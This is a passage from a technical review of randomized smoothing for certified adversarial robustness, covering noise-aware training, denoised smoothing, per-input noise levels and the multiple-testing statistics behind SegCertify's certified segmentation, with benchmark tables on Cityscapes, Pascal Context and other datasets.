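Mohapatra and colleagues raised σ for networks that Cohen and colleagues had trained on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the median accuracy across classes was 91% without noise, 15% at σ = 0.12 and zero at σ = 0.25. On ImageNet, it was 78% without noise, 52% at σ = 0.12, 10% at σ = 0.25 and zero at σ = 0.50. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise has 77% overall accuracy at σ = 0.25, so nearly all of a network's tolerance for noise comes from training with it.

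Cohen and colleagues instead fixed σ at 0.50 and varied the training noise. Certified accuracy was highest when the two matched, and training with too little noise seemed to do more harm than training with too much. Fischer and colleagues' segmentation network was trained with too little noise for σ = 0.5, which probably explains some of its fall from 88% to 34%.

Hase, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness*, fixed the training noise at 0.5 and varied the smoothing noise σ. They trained a small network with four convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 and certified it with 1,000 noisy copies per image. Certified accuracy and radius still traded off against each other, so the trade-off is not only a side effect of training on degraded images, although matching the two noise levels makes it much milder.

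A single network can also cover a range of noise levels. Hase and colleagues drew a random noise level between 0 and 1 for each training image and gave the network that number as an extra input. In tests against attacks, this network could replace networks trained at fixed levels of about 0.37 and above. At lower levels, the networks trained at a fixed level still did better.

### Better training

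Noise-aware training works because it includes images unlike the clean ones. In high dimension, Gaussian noise almost always moves an image far from where it started, so a network trained only on clean images can't be relied on to label noisy ones correctly. Cohen and colleagues also justify the method mathematically. They seek to maximise the logarithm of the probability that f labels a noisy copy correctly, and they make this trainable by replacing f's hard choice of class with its smooth class scores. By Jensen's inequality, the negative of the usual training loss on noisy copies is a lower bound on the resulting objective, so reducing the loss raises the bound.

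In 2019, Salman and colleagues introduced SmoothAdv, which applies adversarial training to the smoothed model. For each training image, it searches within a small ℓ2 distance for the perturbation that most reduces the average score of the right class under noise, then trains on the perturbed image. *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2020) compared the released SmoothAdv models for ImageNet with those of Cohen and colleagues, using the best σ at each radius. Adversarial training raised certified accuracy from 49.0% to 54.6% at radius 0.5 and from 12.0% to 18.0% at radius 3.0, but lowered the best accuracy on clean images from 66.6% to 60.8%.

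Other methods avoid the computation needed to generate attacks during training. MACER, from 2020, adds a term to the loss that directly rewards a larger certified radius. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Alfarra and colleagues, it raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 20.2% to 26.6%, about the same as SmoothAdv's 26.5%, but lost only one point of clean accuracy, compared with four for SmoothAdv. In the same year, Jeong and Shin proposed consistency training, which adds a term penalising different predictions on noisy copies of the same image. This makes the vote more one-sided. They reported certified robustness comparable to or better than the leading methods of the time, with much less computation for training.

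All of these methods raise p at a given σ without changing the radius formula, so the guarantee still holds and the sampling cap still applies.

### Denoising first

Noise-aware training requires retraining the classifier, usually once for each noise level. Denoised smoothing, proposed by Salman and colleagues in 2020, avoids this by putting a denoiser in front of an existing classifier. The pair is treated as the base model, so the certificate remains valid. They trained the denoiser both to restore the image and to make the classifier's output on the restored image match its output on the clean one. The method also works for a commercial service that returns only predictions.

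Carlini and colleagues improved the approach in 2023 by using an existing diffusion model as the denoiser. A diffusion model is an image generator trained to remove Gaussian noise of known strength, which is also the denoiser's task in smoothing. They matched the model's noise setting to σ, ran a single denoising step and passed the result to an ordinary high-accuracy classifier, with no further training. This method reached 71% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5, up from 49% in 2019 and 14 percentage points above the previous best.

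The classifier was also far stronger than the 2019 network, so the improvement was not due to the denoiser alone. But much of the method's appeal is that it can use such a classifier unchanged. Laousy and colleagues later applied the same idea to segmentation.

### A different noise level for each input

An image far from any decision boundary could tolerate a larger σ and gain a larger certified radius, while an image close to a boundary would do better with a smaller σ. Alfarra and colleagues therefore choose σ separately for each image. Their algorithm starts from the σ used in training and adjusts it by gradient ascent to increase the estimated certified radius, without changing the network. It lowered σ from 0.5 to 0.368 for one image and raised it from 0.25 to 0.423 for another.

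Choosing the noise level for each image reportedly raised the certified accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet networks at radius 0.5 from 49.0% to 53.6% without retraining, and to 58.4% when training also used per-image noise levels. Clean accuracy rose slightly too, so the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy seems to loosen.

The radius formula assumes the same σ at the original image and at every perturbed version of it. If σ depends on the input, an attacker who changes the image also changes the noise, so the smoothed model's prediction comes from a different vote than the one used for the certificate. Súkeník and colleagues give an example in two dimensions. Let the base model return class 1 inside a circle of radius 1 and class 0 everywhere else. At a point 50 units from the centre, class 0 keeps its lead as the noise grows, so the algorithm keeps raising σ until the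 claimed radius exceeds 50. The certificate is false because that radius covers the centre of the circle, where the same algorithm, starting from σ = 0.25, reduces the noise and returns class 1.

On real images, much smaller differences in σ are enough to invalidate the proof. The noise added to a CIFAR-10 image nearly always has a length close to 55σ, which is 27.7, give or take 0.35, at σ = 0.5 and 26.3 at σ = 0.475. A base model could return class A when the noise is longer than 27 and class B when it is shorter. Lowering σ by 5% would then turn a 98% vote for A into a 98% vote for B, even if the image had barely changed. No trained network is likely to behave like this, but a certificate that uses only p must hold even for a model that does.

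Súkeník and colleagues showed that with p = 0.999, no certificate of this kind can cover a perturbed image whose σ is below 95.3% of the original image's on CIFAR-10, or below 99.4% on ImageNet. Certifying a useful distance requires σ to vary even less. They also proved that, for the same p and σ at the original image, letting σ vary elsewhere can never increase the certified radius.

Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge the problem and add a memory to fix it. The system stores every image it has certified, with its label and certified ball. A new image that falls inside a stored ball gets the stored label, and the system trims any new ball that overlaps a stored one with a different label. No such clash occurred in their experiments, so the memory did not change the results.

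Súkeník and colleagues object that this guarantee is much weaker than the usual one. The answers depend on the order in which images arrive, and two devices with separate memories can give different labels inside the same certified ball. The absence of clashes is also poor evidence that the radii are right. CIFAR-10 test images lie so far apart that one could assign each a radius of 4 or 5 without any calculation and probably still see no clash. This objection seems decisive for comparisons, because the 53.6% and 58.4% do not measure the same thing as the 49.0%.

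Varying the noise by image gains much less when the certificate is valid. Súkeník and colleagues let σ grow slowly with an image's average distance from its 20 nearest training images, by at most 1% or 2% per unit of ℓ2 distance, and derived a correct radius for that rule. On CIFAR-10 it beat constant noise at levels of 0.12 and 0.25, mainly because certified accuracy fell less abruptly near the largest radius that the number of samples allowed. It was generally worse at 0.50. Clean accuracy and the gaps between classes did not change significantly. The calculation was numerically unstable for ImageNet.

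Hase and colleagues instead used a second network to select σ. They smooth this selector too, by taking the median of its outputs on noisy copies, which bounds how much an attacker can change the selected σ. They then certify the image at noise levels within those bounds and keep the smallest radius. This avoids the strict limits above because they measure the vote at the other noise levels instead of assuming the worst case. But a full guarantee would have to cover every level within the bounds, and they tested only three per image. When the attacker could target the selector, the certified results were close to those of constant noise at small radii and worse at larger ones.

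### ImageNet results in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods have overtaken the 2019 figures by a wide margin. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, from April 2026, compares several of them at σ = 0.5. The comparison includes UCAN, a 2025 method that uses asymmetric noise, and a 2022 method that averages an ensemble of networks. The entries are certified accuracy in per cent and seconds per image:

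| Method | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard smoothing, noise-trained | 56.5 | 52.7 | 45.4 | 34.6 | 123.5 |
| Ensemble, noise-trained | 61.2 | 56.5 | 50.1 | 39.6 | 120.3 |
| UCAN, noise-trained | 65.3 | 62.0 | 58.9 | 50.1 | 121.6 |
| Laplace-Bridged Smoothing | 67.0 | 62.5 | 58.2 | 46.5 | 10.8 |

UCAN has the highest certified accuracy at radii 0.5 and 1.0. It adds stronger noise in some directions than in others, and its guarantee extends further where the noise is stronger. Its figures are therefore comparable with those of the other methods only if the radius is measured in the direction with the weakest noise.

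Laplace-Bridged Smoothing performs best at the smaller radii, takes less than a tenth of the time and needs no noise-aware training. It runs the network once on the clean image, treats the network as approximately linear around that image, and calculates how Gaussian noise would spread the class scores. It then replaces that spread with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over probabilities that add up to one. It draws 100,000 samples from this distribution, which takes little compute, and estimates p as the share of samples in which the leading class has the highest probability.

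The confidence bound on this estimate covers sampling error in the 100,000 draws, but not the error from the linear approximation or the Dirichlet substitute. The paper proves that the substitute is close when the scores vary little, but its bound on the error contains an unspecified constant and isn't used to compute the certified radius. The paper's own results suggest that the error is large. With CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, standard smoothing at σ = 0.5 certified the right label for 8.4% of images at radius 0, and Laplace-Bridged Smoothing did so for 85.4%. Standard smoothing counts votes on real noisy copies, and with 100,000 of them it misses hardly any image on which the right class has a majority. If both figures come from the same network, as the set-up implies, the new method wrongly finds a majority for the right class on about three-quarters of the images. The ImageNet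 gap is similar, at 0.4% against 67.0%. The new method's accuracies therefore describe the substitute, and the theorem gives no guarantee for the smoothed network itself.

The comparison also leaves out denoised smoothing, which Carlini and colleagues used in 2023 to reach 71% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. Every method in the comparison falls short of that figure at the same radius, although Carlini and colleagues could choose the best σ for that radius, while the comparison fixes σ at 0.5.

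## What statistics demands when every pixel is certified at once

Certifying a whole-image label relies on one vote, while segmenting a full Cityscapes frame involves a separate vote for each of its 2,097,152 pixels. A useful guarantee has to hold for all the certified pixels together, because a single perturbation acts on the entire image. Fischer and colleagues first examined two direct ways to extend the classifier procedure CERTIFY to segmentation. Both fail for reasons largely unrelated to the quality of the segmentation model.

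### Two direct extensions

The theorem allows the entire label map to be treated as a single class, so one test would cover the whole image. Two noisy copies then count toward the same class only if the base model labels every pixel identically in both, so a label map can't occur more often than any one of the labels in it. If a single pixel gets its most frequent label in only 45% of the copies, no map can have a majority, however stable the other two million pixels are.

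Small errors also add up. If each pixel independently departed from its usual label in one copy out of a million, only 12% of the copies would produce the usual map. Real errors cluster, so assuming independence overstates the problem, but noise that shifts the outline of one car by a pixel still creates a new map.

The other option is to run CERTIFY on each pixel separately and use the smallest radius for the whole map. At σ = 0.25, a pixel with a top-class probability p of 0.99 has a certified radius of 0.58, and one with p = 0.55 has a radius of 0.03. An image with two million pixels of the first kind and one of the second therefore gets a radius of 0.03. If CERTIFY abstains on that one pixel, the map gets no certificate. Fischer and colleagues call this the problem of bad components, and a street scene will always have such pixels along the edges of objects.

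One remedy is to leave out the bad pixels and certify the rest. This requires judging each of the two million pixels from a limited number of noisy copies of the image, and any of those judgments could be wrong.

### Two million chances to be wrong

CERTIFY certifies a single image label with a failure probability α of 0.001. If we ran a test with that failure probability on every pixel of a Cityscapes frame, and every pixel was slightly too unstable to certify, we'd expect about 2,100 false certificates. The claim that all the certified pixels are safe would then almost certainly be false.

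Certifying every pixel at once is a multiple-testing problem. The usual standard for a joint claim is the family-wise error rate, the probability that at least one test gives a false positive, which here is a false certificate. The simplest way to control this rate is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. If each of N pixels has a failure probability of α/N, the sum is at most α. This is the Bonferroni correction. For a full frame with α = 0.001, each pixel's test may fail with probability at most 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰.

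The union bound holds however the tests depend on one another. This matters in segmentation because all the pixels are voted on using the same noisy copies, and neighbouring pixels tend to fail together. This dependence also makes the correction stricter than necessary. Hemerik (2026) explains in *Multiple Testing* that strong positive dependence pushes the true family-wise error rate far below α, but users rarely know the dependence well enough to exploit it.

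The Holm correction certifies every pixel that Bonferroni does and can certify more, without any assumption about dependence. It sorts the pixels by p-value, starting with the smallest, which is the strongest evidence of stability. It compares the first p-value with α/N, the second with α/(N − 1) and so on, and certifies pixels until a p-value exceeds its cutoff.

Hemerik gives a short proof that, even with the looser cutoffs, the chance of certifying any unstable pixel is at most α. Suppose that M of the pixels are truly unstable. By the union bound, the chance that any of them has a p-value of α/M or less is at most α. If none does, Holm's method makes no mistakes, because until it certifies an unstable pixel, all M remain uncertified, which keeps the cutoff at or below α/M, too low for any of them to pass.

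### How SegCertify works

SegCertify combines its stability threshold τ, which the user sets in advance at 0.5 or more, with one of these corrections:

1. As in CERTIFY, guess the leading class from a small first batch of noisy copies and count the votes for it in n fresh ones, but do this separately at each pixel.
2. For each pixel, calculate the probability that a class with a true share of exactly τ would win at least that many votes. This is the p-value of a one-sided binomial test.
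3. Apply the Holm or Bonferroni correction to all N p-values, with an overall failure probability of α.
4. Return the guessed class for each pixel that passes, and abstain on the rest. All the certified pixels share the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(τ).

By the classifier theorem, every pixel with p above τ has a radius of at least σΦ⁻¹(τ), so all certified pixels share that radius. At τ = 0.75, it is 0.67σ. A pixel that doesn't clear the threshold loses its own label but doesn't reduce the shared radius.

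With this design, a very stable pixel doesn't get a larger certified radius for its extra stability. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) notes that the Holm correction also works with a different threshold for each output. A user could therefore set higher thresholds for pixels where the first batch looks unanimous, as long as they fix those thresholds before counting the second batch.

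Alternatively, one could compute a Bonferroni-corrected lower bound on p for every pixel and give each pixel its own radius. All the radii would be valid together, but Holm's improvement on Bonferroni does not carry over as simply to confidence bounds. Later work has mostly kept the single threshold. For example, *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) reuses the threshold and the theorem to certify maps that explain a classifier's decision.

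### What the guarantee covers

With probability at least 1 − α over the random noise, SegCertify returns a class whose probability is above τ at every pixel it certifies. In that case, no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below R can change the smoothed model's class at any of those pixels.

Fischer and colleagues make the slightly stronger claim that the thresholded model, including its option to abstain, returns the same output throughout the radius. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) repeats this claim, but it isn't quite true. For a pixel with p = 0.76, a flat decision boundary, τ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, the certified radius is 0.17, but a perturbation of length 0.01 towards the boundary lowers p to 0.747, which makes the thresholded model abstain.

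The classifier theorem guarantees that p stays above one half, but not that it stays above τ. As with PREDICT, an attacker therefore can't turn a certified "road" into "pedestrian" but may be able to turn it into "no answer". When τ is 0.75, ruling that out for every perturbation up to R would require p to exceed 0.91 on the unperturbed image. This hardly matters for a benchmark, but it may matter a great deal for a vehicle that has to act on an unlabelled patch of road.

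The failure probability α applies to each image separately. Over a thousand video frames certified at α = 0.001, the expected number of frames with at least one false certificate could be as high as one. Guaranteeing the whole video at the same level would require dividing α again by the number of frames.

### A simulated model with one bad component

To compare the methods, Fischer and colleagues simulated a segmentation model with 100 components to represent pixels, and made one of them bad. They varied the components' error rate and the number of noisy copies. Because they knew the true stability of every component, they could attribute any abstention on a stable component to a failure of the statistics rather than the network.

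Both direct extensions lost their certificates at low error rates, while SegCertify continued to certify most components. Sampling more copies can't help the method that treats the whole map as one class. If each of 100 components is wrong 5% of the time and the errors are independent, fewer than 1% of copies get every component right, and no map has a majority however many copies are sampled.

SegCertify also certified fewer components as the error rate approached 10%. A shortage of votes explains this better than wrong guesses from the first batch, the cause Fischer and colleagues give. With τ = 0.75, 100 copies and α = 0.001 split over 100 components, a component needs 93 votes to pass the Bonferroni cutoff. A component with a 10% error rate gets 90 on average and reaches 93 only about a fifth of the time. Wrong guesses are far rarer. Even with only ten copies in the first batch, the right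 class would fail to win a majority about once in 600 attempts.

The same calculation shows when the Holm correction helps. At a 5% error rate, about 87% of the ordinary components reach 93 votes and pass. Only about 13 components then remain, so the cutoff becomes several times looser and nearly all of them pass too. At a 10% error rate, too few components pass at the start to loosen the cutoff much, so Holm raises the share that pass from about 21% to at most 32%. This agrees with Hemerik's general observation that Holm gains most when many of the tests have strong evidence.

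### What the pixel count costs

A Cityscapes frame has about 21,000 times as many pixels as the simulated model had components. The cost is easiest to see for a pixel that wins all n votes, which is the best result possible. Its p-value is τⁿ, the probability that n votes in a row would go to a class whose true share is τ. It can pass only if

τⁿ ≤ α/N.

The highest provable τ with n copies is therefore (α/N)^(1/n). For a single prediction, N is 1, which gives the sampling cap on a classifier's radius. The table compares the two cases at α = 0.001.

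| Noisy copies (n) | One prediction: highest τ | One prediction: largest R | Full frame: highest τ | Full frame: largest R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.807 | 0.87σ |
| 300 | 0.977 | 2.00σ | 0.931 | 1.48σ |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 2.46σ | 0.979 | 2.03σ |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 3.20σ | 0.9979 | 2.86σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ | 0.99979 | 3.52σ |

Holm's method has the same limit as Bonferroni's. It first compares the smallest p-value with α/N, and no pixel can have a smaller p-value than a unanimous one, whose noisy samples all receive the same label. If the unanimous pixels fail, Holm's method certifies nothing and every pixel abstains. If they pass, they all pass together, because the rising cutoffs treat tied p-values alike, as Lehmann and Romano (2005) note in *Generalizations of the Familywise Error Rate*.

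The certified share should therefore drop suddenly to zero as τ crosses the limit. In Fischer and colleagues' tests on real images with 300 copies, certification collapsed just above τ = 0.92, close to the calculated limit of 0.931. Even just below the limit, the first pixel to pass can have at most one dissenting vote out of 300 at τ = 0.92, and none at τ = 0.93.

Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, attributes part of the corresponding drop for classifiers to the standard confidence bound. With 100 copies, the bound can't exceed 0.933, so for any true p above that, its failure probability is zero, below the permitted 0.001. He adds a random draw to the calculation, which raises the failure probability to exactly the permitted level, α.

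The same trick would help little with a full frame. With 100 copies, a unanimous pixel would pass about 20% of the time at τ = 0.82 but only 0.5% at τ = 0.85. The pass rate would fall steeply instead of all at once, but at nearly the same τ as before.

Because of this limit, using fewer noisy copies requires a higher noise level. To certify a radius of 0.5 over a full frame, σ must be at least 0.58 with 100 copies, 0.25 with 1,000, and 0.18 with 10,000. For a single prediction, 0.33 would be enough with 100 copies. Segmentation networks are slow and use a lot of memory, so it is tempting to use few copies, but the extra noise makes the base model less accurate, and no statistical method can repair that.

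However, lifting this limit takes relatively few extra copies. A unanimous pixel needs log(N/α)/log(1/τ) copies, which grows only with the logarithm of the pixel count. To prove τ = 0.933, a single prediction needs 100 copies, and a full frame of two million pixels needs 311, about three times as many. At τ = 0.75, the numbers are 25 and 75.

Massena and colleagues summarise Fischer and colleagues as finding that the naive approach needs too many samples to certify all the pixels. For stable pixels, the arithmetic doesn't support that explanation of the lost accuracy. A better correction wouldn't help these pixels much either. If neighbouring pixels were so dependent that the frame behaved like 1,000 independent tests, a correction that exploited this perfectly would reduce the number of copies needed from 311 to 200. Even if all two million pixels behaved like one, certifying them would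 still take 100 copies.

### Pixels near the threshold

Most of the pixels that lose certification when every pixel is certified at once are stable, but not by a wide margin. With τ = 0.75 and 100 noisy copies, a single prediction needs 89 votes to pass, while a pixel in a full frame needs 98 under the Bonferroni correction. A pixel with p = 0.95 is well above the threshold, yet it reaches 98 votes only 12% of the time. It would need a p of about 0.97 to have an even chance.

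Holm's method lowers the requirement slightly. Once 90% of the pixels have passed, 97 votes are enough, and the chance that a pixel with p = 0.95 passes rises to 26%. The gain is smaller than in the simulation because the last tenth of a Cityscapes frame still contains 200,000 pixels.

With so few copies, SegCertify mainly certifies pixels that are far more stable than τ requires, but gives them only the radius for τ. At σ = 0.25, a true p of 0.97 corresponds to a radius of 0.47, but SegCertify certifies only 0.17, the radius for τ = 0.75. Many pixels with a true p between 0.75 and 0.97 get no certificate, although that is high enough for the 0.17 radius.

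More copies fix this, but the number needed depends heavily on the distance between p and τ. The table gives the approximate number for a 50% chance of certification at τ = 0.75, using the Bonferroni cutoff. In the first row the vote is always unanimous, so certification always succeeds.

| True p | One prediction | Full frame |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 25 | 75 |
| 0.95 | 40 | 140 |
| 0.90 | 75 | 270 |
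| 0.80 | 700 | 2,700 |
| 0.76 | 18,000 | 70,000 |

In every row, certifying two million predictions instead of one takes three or four times as many copies. A pixel with p = 0.76 needs more than 900 times as many copies as a perfectly stable pixel. For p close to τ, the number of copies grows roughly as 1/(p − τ)², so halving the margin roughly quadruples the number needed.

When σ rises, the base model's votes spread out and more pixels fall towards τ, where certifying them takes many more samples, or below it, where certification is impossible. The correction for multiple testing doesn't change. SegCertify's Cityscapes results at σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5 used the same number of pixels, failure probability and threshold of 0.75, so multiple testing can't have caused the drop in certified accuracy on its own. It may have made the drop worse by causing abstentions on moderately stable pixels,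 but the abstention rate alone doesn't show how many pixels fell below τ and how many only needed more samples.

One way to find out would be to keep sampling. A fixed-size test doesn't allow this, because retesting after an inconclusive vote raises the probability of a false certificate. Voráček solves this for classifiers with confidence sequences, which are bounds that remain valid after every sample, so the user can stop as soon as the answer is clear. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, his best version needed an average of 531 noisy copies per image to decide whether the radius held, compared with 1,976 for an earlier adaptive method.

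Segmentation would probably benefit less than classification. In classification, the network can move on to the next image once an easy one is settled. In segmentation, each run produces votes for all the pixels, so settling the easy ones doesn't reduce the computation needed for the next run. The total number of runs depends on the hardest pixels that the user still wants to resolve, and there will always be some with p almost exactly at τ. Someone therefore has to decide when resolving the remaining abstentions is no longer worth the computation.

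Massena and colleagues report that the published implementation of localized smoothing, a later method that adapts the noise to different parts of the image, uses 153,600 noisy copies and takes 1,204 seconds per image. With that many copies, SegCertify would have an even chance of certifying a pixel with p = 0.757 in a full frame.

### Tolerating a few false certificates

A user who can accept a few false certificates doesn't need such strict tests. Lehmann and Romano proved that if every test uses the cutoff kα/N instead of α/N, the probability of k or more false positives is at most α. This is because the expected number of false positives is at most kα, and the probability that a nonnegative quantity reaches k is at most its average divided by k. Like Bonferroni's method, this one works under any dependence between the tests, and a stepwise version similar to Holm's improves on it.

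Fischer and colleagues tried this in simulation with up to a million components. They allowed error budgets of one, two or four false certificates, and also budgets of 0.1% and 1% of all components. Tolerating b false certificates corresponds to k = b + 1. A budget that is a fixed share of the pixels makes the cutoff independent of the image size, because k grows in step with N. For a full frame, 100 copies and α = 0.001, the limits for a unanimous pixel are:

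| False certificates tolerated | Highest τ | Largest R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.807 | 0.87σ |
| 4 | 0.820 | 0.92σ |
| 0.1% of pixels (2,097) | 0.871 | 1.13σ |
| 1% of pixels (20,971) | 0.891 | 1.23σ |

Allowing a few false certificates barely changes the result, because the cutoff affects the limit only through its logarithm. Allowing them on 1% of pixels gives a radius about 40% larger, but that is 20,971 pixels, enough to fill a square about 145 pixels wide. The guarantee doesn't restrict where the false certificates fall, and since neighbouring pixels tend to fail together, they could all lie on one pedestrian.

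Hemerik adds that a procedure with such a budget could approve b tests picked at random and still satisfy the definition. He thinks limiting the proportion of false positives is often more appealing. For segmentation, this could mean guaranteeing that, for example, at most 1% of the certified pixels have false certificates. This limit would allow fewer false certificates when fewer pixels are certified, but it would still not protect any particular object.

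Using more noisy copies is a better option than either kind of tolerance. Raising n from 100 to 311 lifts the limit on the certified radius of a unanimous pixel to 1.50σ, higher than the 1% budget does, without tolerating any false certificates.

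## Benchmark results for segmentation as noise increases

Fischer and colleagues measured how SegCertify's certified accuracy falls as σ rises on two datasets, Cityscapes and Pascal Context. Pascal Context contains everyday photographs, which they resized to 480 × 480 pixels and scored in 59 classes. For each dataset, they trained HRNet, a convolutional segmentation network, with noise at σ = 0.25. They then certified 100 images, using 100 noisy copies of each, a threshold τ of 0.75 and a failure probability of 0.001. The last row of the table comes from Laousy and colleagues, who ran the same network at σ = 1 with the same settings.

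| Model | Radius | Cityscapes: accuracy | Mean IoU | Abstained | Pascal: accuracy | Mean IoU | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | none | 97% | 0.81 | 0% | 77% | 0.42 | 0% |
| Noise-trained, clean input | none | 91% | 0.57 | 0% | 53% | 0.18 | 0% |
| SegCertify, σ = 0.25 | 0.17 | 88% | 0.59 | 11% | 55% | 0.22 | 22% |
| SegCertify, σ = 0.33 | 0.22 | 78% | 0.43 | 20% | 46% | 0.18 | 34% |
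| SegCertify, σ = 0.5 | 0.34 | 34% | 0.06 | 40% | 17% | 0.03 | 41% |
| SegCertify, σ = 1 | 0.67 | 6% | 0.00 | 31% | 8% | 0.00 | 13% |

At σ = 0.25, nearly all the loss in performance comes from training on noisy images, which reduced mean IoU on Cityscapes from 0.81 to 0.57 and accuracy on Pascal from 77% to 53% before any smoothing. Smoothing then lowered accuracy on Cityscapes by only three more points.

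Noisy training probably lowers accuracy less than the clean-input row suggests, because that row also includes the effect of testing a network on clean images after training it on noisy ones. On Pascal, accuracy rose from 53% on clean images to 55% with noise at σ = 0.25, even though SegCertify abstained on 22% of pixels. Abstaining can't raise accuracy, so the noise must have improved the predicted labels.

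Above the training level, the noise at prediction does the damage. Between σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, accuracy fell by 54 points on Cityscapes, of which abstention accounts for 29 and wrong labels for about 25. On Pascal, the 38 lost points divide evenly between the two. At σ = 1, abstention fell again while accuracy almost vanished. SegCertify then abstained on only 13% of Pascal pixels and labelled 8% correctly, which leaves roughly four-fifths with a certified but wrong label. (Pixels in unused classes make these shares approximate.)

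### The same pattern on four datasets

*Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* proposes an alternative to SegCertify and uses SegCertify as the baseline, testing 200 images from each of four datasets. ACDC contains street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness, and COCO-Stuff-10K has photographs labelled in 171 classes. With the same threshold and number of copies as before, SegCertify's certified accuracy was as follows, with abstention in brackets:

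| Dataset | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.33 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 89% (7%) | 81% (14%) | 41% (26%) |
| ACDC | 67% (21%) | 57% (27%) | 25% (26%) |
| Pascal Context | 57% (20%) | 46% (31%) | 15% (41%) |
| COCO-Stuff-10K | 58% (20%) | 52% (28%) | 31% (45%) |

The fall steepens between σ = 0.33 and σ = 0.5 on every dataset, but this is not four independent confirmations. The first three rows use the weights that Fischer and colleagues released, and the ACDC row uses the Cityscapes network without retraining. All the networks trained with noise at σ = 0.25. (The Cityscapes figures differ from those in the previous table, probably because the two groups used different images and may have counted unlabelled pixels differently.)

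The types of error differed by dataset. On ACDC, abstention hardly changed between σ = 0.33 and σ = 0.5, while certified wrong labels rose from about 16% of pixels to 49%. On COCO-Stuff, wrong labels rose only from 20% to 24%, and abstention caused most of the loss. Of the three networks, only the COCO-Stuff one was trained on alternating noisy and clean batches. That may have made it less prone to confident mistakes, although the datasets differ in too many other ways to be sure. It was also the only network whose accuracy on clean images, 65%, was well above its certified accuracy at σ = 0.25. The ACDC network had 61% accuracy on clean images and 67% certified accuracy, which again suggests that the networks trained only on noisy images do worse without noise.

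A stricter run of the same experiment helps show whether the abstentions come from too few samples. With 500 copies and a threshold of 0.95, a Cityscapes pixel needs at least 499 votes for one class to pass the Bonferroni correction. At σ = 0.25, 88% of pixels still passed, so the votes on most pixels were nearly unanimous. At σ = 0.5, 61% passed, but only 36% of all pixels were both certified and correct, so the network gave the same wrong answer almost every time on about a quarter of the pixels.

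The statistical correction made very little difference on real images. When Fischer and colleagues replaced the Holm correction with Bonferroni, accuracy at full scale fell by at most 0.2 points, and at σ = 0.5 it did not measurably change. They conclude that most pixels have a top-class probability far from the threshold. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because with 100 noisy copies Holm rarely reduces the number of votes a pixel needs by more than one. The near-unanimous votes in the stricter run are better evidence.

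### Small classes lose the most

Accuracy understates the damage from noise because a few large classes cover most of a street scene. When σ rose from 0.25 to 0.33, the Cityscapes accuracy of Fischer and colleagues' network fell by 11%, while its mean IoU fell by 27%. At σ = 0.5, accuracy was 39% of its value at σ = 0.25, and mean IoU was only a tenth of its value.

Accuracy and mean IoU can diverge when a few classes cover most of the pixels. In a scene with 19 classes, for example, five large ones, such as road and building, might cover 90% of the pixels. A model that labels those pixels perfectly and assigns everything else to one of the five classes has an accuracy of 90%. Its mean IoU is at most 5/19, or 0.26, because the 14 small classes, including pedestrians and traffic signs, each score zero.

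In the four-dataset experiments, SegCertify's accuracy on Cityscapes averaged over all pixels fell from 89% to 41% as σ rose from 0.25 to 0.5, and its accuracy averaged over classes fell from 65% to 11%. Even at σ = 0.25, it abstained on 21% of the pixels in an average class, compared with 7% of all pixels.

The problem also occurs without smoothing. Massena and colleagues certify a Cityscapes network by limiting how fast its outputs can change with the input. For attacks with an ℓ2 norm of 0.1, they guarantee that about 82% of pixels stay correct, but their guaranteed IoU for the class "person" is only 0.04.

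### Abstention near object boundaries

Small objects have a lot of edge for their area, and edges are where SegCertify abstains most often. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* measures this by marking a band of pixels around every change of class in the true label map, using a margin of ten pixels. The results cover 100 images per dataset at σ = 0.25:

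| Dataset | Abstained: boundary | Abstained: elsewhere | Certified accuracy: boundary | Certified accuracy: elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 19.3% | 5.1% | 71% | 92% |
| ACDC | 35.0% | 20.2% | 43% | 64% |
| Pascal Context | 26.8% | 20.0% | 37% | 56% |
| COCO-Stuff-10K | 26.4% | 20.5% | 44% | 54% |

Abstention on Cityscapes is nearly four times as common near boundaries as elsewhere, but the difference is much smaller on Pascal and COCO-Stuff. The overall abstention rate on Cityscapes was 7.3%, which implies that the boundary band covers about 15% of the image and contains about 40% of the abstentions. On the other three datasets, the band contains about a tenth to a quarter of abstentions.

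Uncertainty about an object's class must therefore cause many of the remaining abstentions. On abstained pixels, the votes are often split between related classes, such as clouds and other sky in COCO-Stuff or floor and ground in Pascal. In Cityscapes, they are also split between less obviously related classes, such as building and vegetation or building and person. These experiments did not measure boundary abstention at higher noise, so they do not show whether the collapse at σ = 0.5 begins at object boundaries.

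### Shrinking the image restores most of the accuracy

The collapse at σ = 0.5 has two possible causes. The noise may have destroyed the information needed to label the pixels, or the network may have failed to use information that was still there, because it had trained on half as much noise. Fischer and colleagues ran another experiment that separates the two fairly well. They added noise to the full-size image as before, but shrank the noisy image before giving it to the same network, and enlarged the output again afterwards. SegCertify then certified the full-size label map, so the radii keep the same meaning. The Cityscapes results were:

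| Scale | Undefended: mean IoU | σ = 0.25: accuracy | σ = 0.25: mean IoU | σ = 0.5: accuracy | σ = 0.5: mean IoU | σ = 0.5: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 88% | 0.59 | 34% | 0.06 | 40% |
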